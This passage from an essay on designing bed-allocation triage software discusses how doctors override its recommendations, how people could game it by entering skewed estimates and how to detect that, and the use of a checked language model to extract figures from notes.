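A button marked "override" could satisfy the letter of such a rule without helping anybody. If accepting the recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a ten-minute form, a tired doctor will accept too often. Asking for one short reason in both cases would remove that bias. The reason should also identify the kind of disagreement, because each kind needs a different response:

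- **A fact is wrong or missing.** Someone corrects the record and the software recalculates.
- **An option is missing.** Someone adds it, for instance when another hospital can take B.
- **The doctor disagrees with the values.** The case goes to the committee that chose them, since new medical data won't settle it.

When a doctor rejects the advice but can't name a fact, option or value as the reason, a second doctor should review the case if there is time. The first doctor may have noticed something that is hard to describe, or may prefer one of the patients.

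### Who supplies the facts

Someone who can't override the software may still be able to control its recommendation through what they enter, as JEREMY's dependence on the wording of one entry showed. A doctor who wants A to have the bed on Monday can enter B's chance as 0.34 instead of 0.6. The software will then recommend A, and its records will show that the doctor followed its advice.

To detect whether people are adjusting their estimates to get a particular result, two people could enter the same sample of cases without seeing each other's figures. Ordinary disagreement should fall on both sides of the true value. If one doctor's estimates for the patients who lose out are repeatedly just below the point at which the recommendation changes, somebody should ask why. Hiding the running totals until every entry is complete would also make it harder to aim for a particular result.

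Patients and their families know things the record leaves out, such as how B feels about living with a disability. They also have a stake in the result, as does a doctor who has looked after B for a week. The software should show where each fact came from and when, so that the decision-maker can check the ones that matter most. In the bed case, checking the estimate of B's chance with the bed is more important than checking B's exact age, because a modest error in that estimate can reverse the recommendation.

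If the facts are in free-text notes, a language model could fill in the survival chances and years of life, with a quotation from the notes beside each figure. Once a member of staff has checked the figures, an ordinary program can do the arithmetic. Emotional language could then affect the recommendation only by changing a figure that people can see. Testing the emotional pair this way would also show where a fault lies. If the description of A's fear lowers the figure for A's chance of survival without the bed from 0.5 to 0.2, A's gain rises from 3.0 life-years to 6.0, level with B's, and the builder knows the mistake came from reading the notes.
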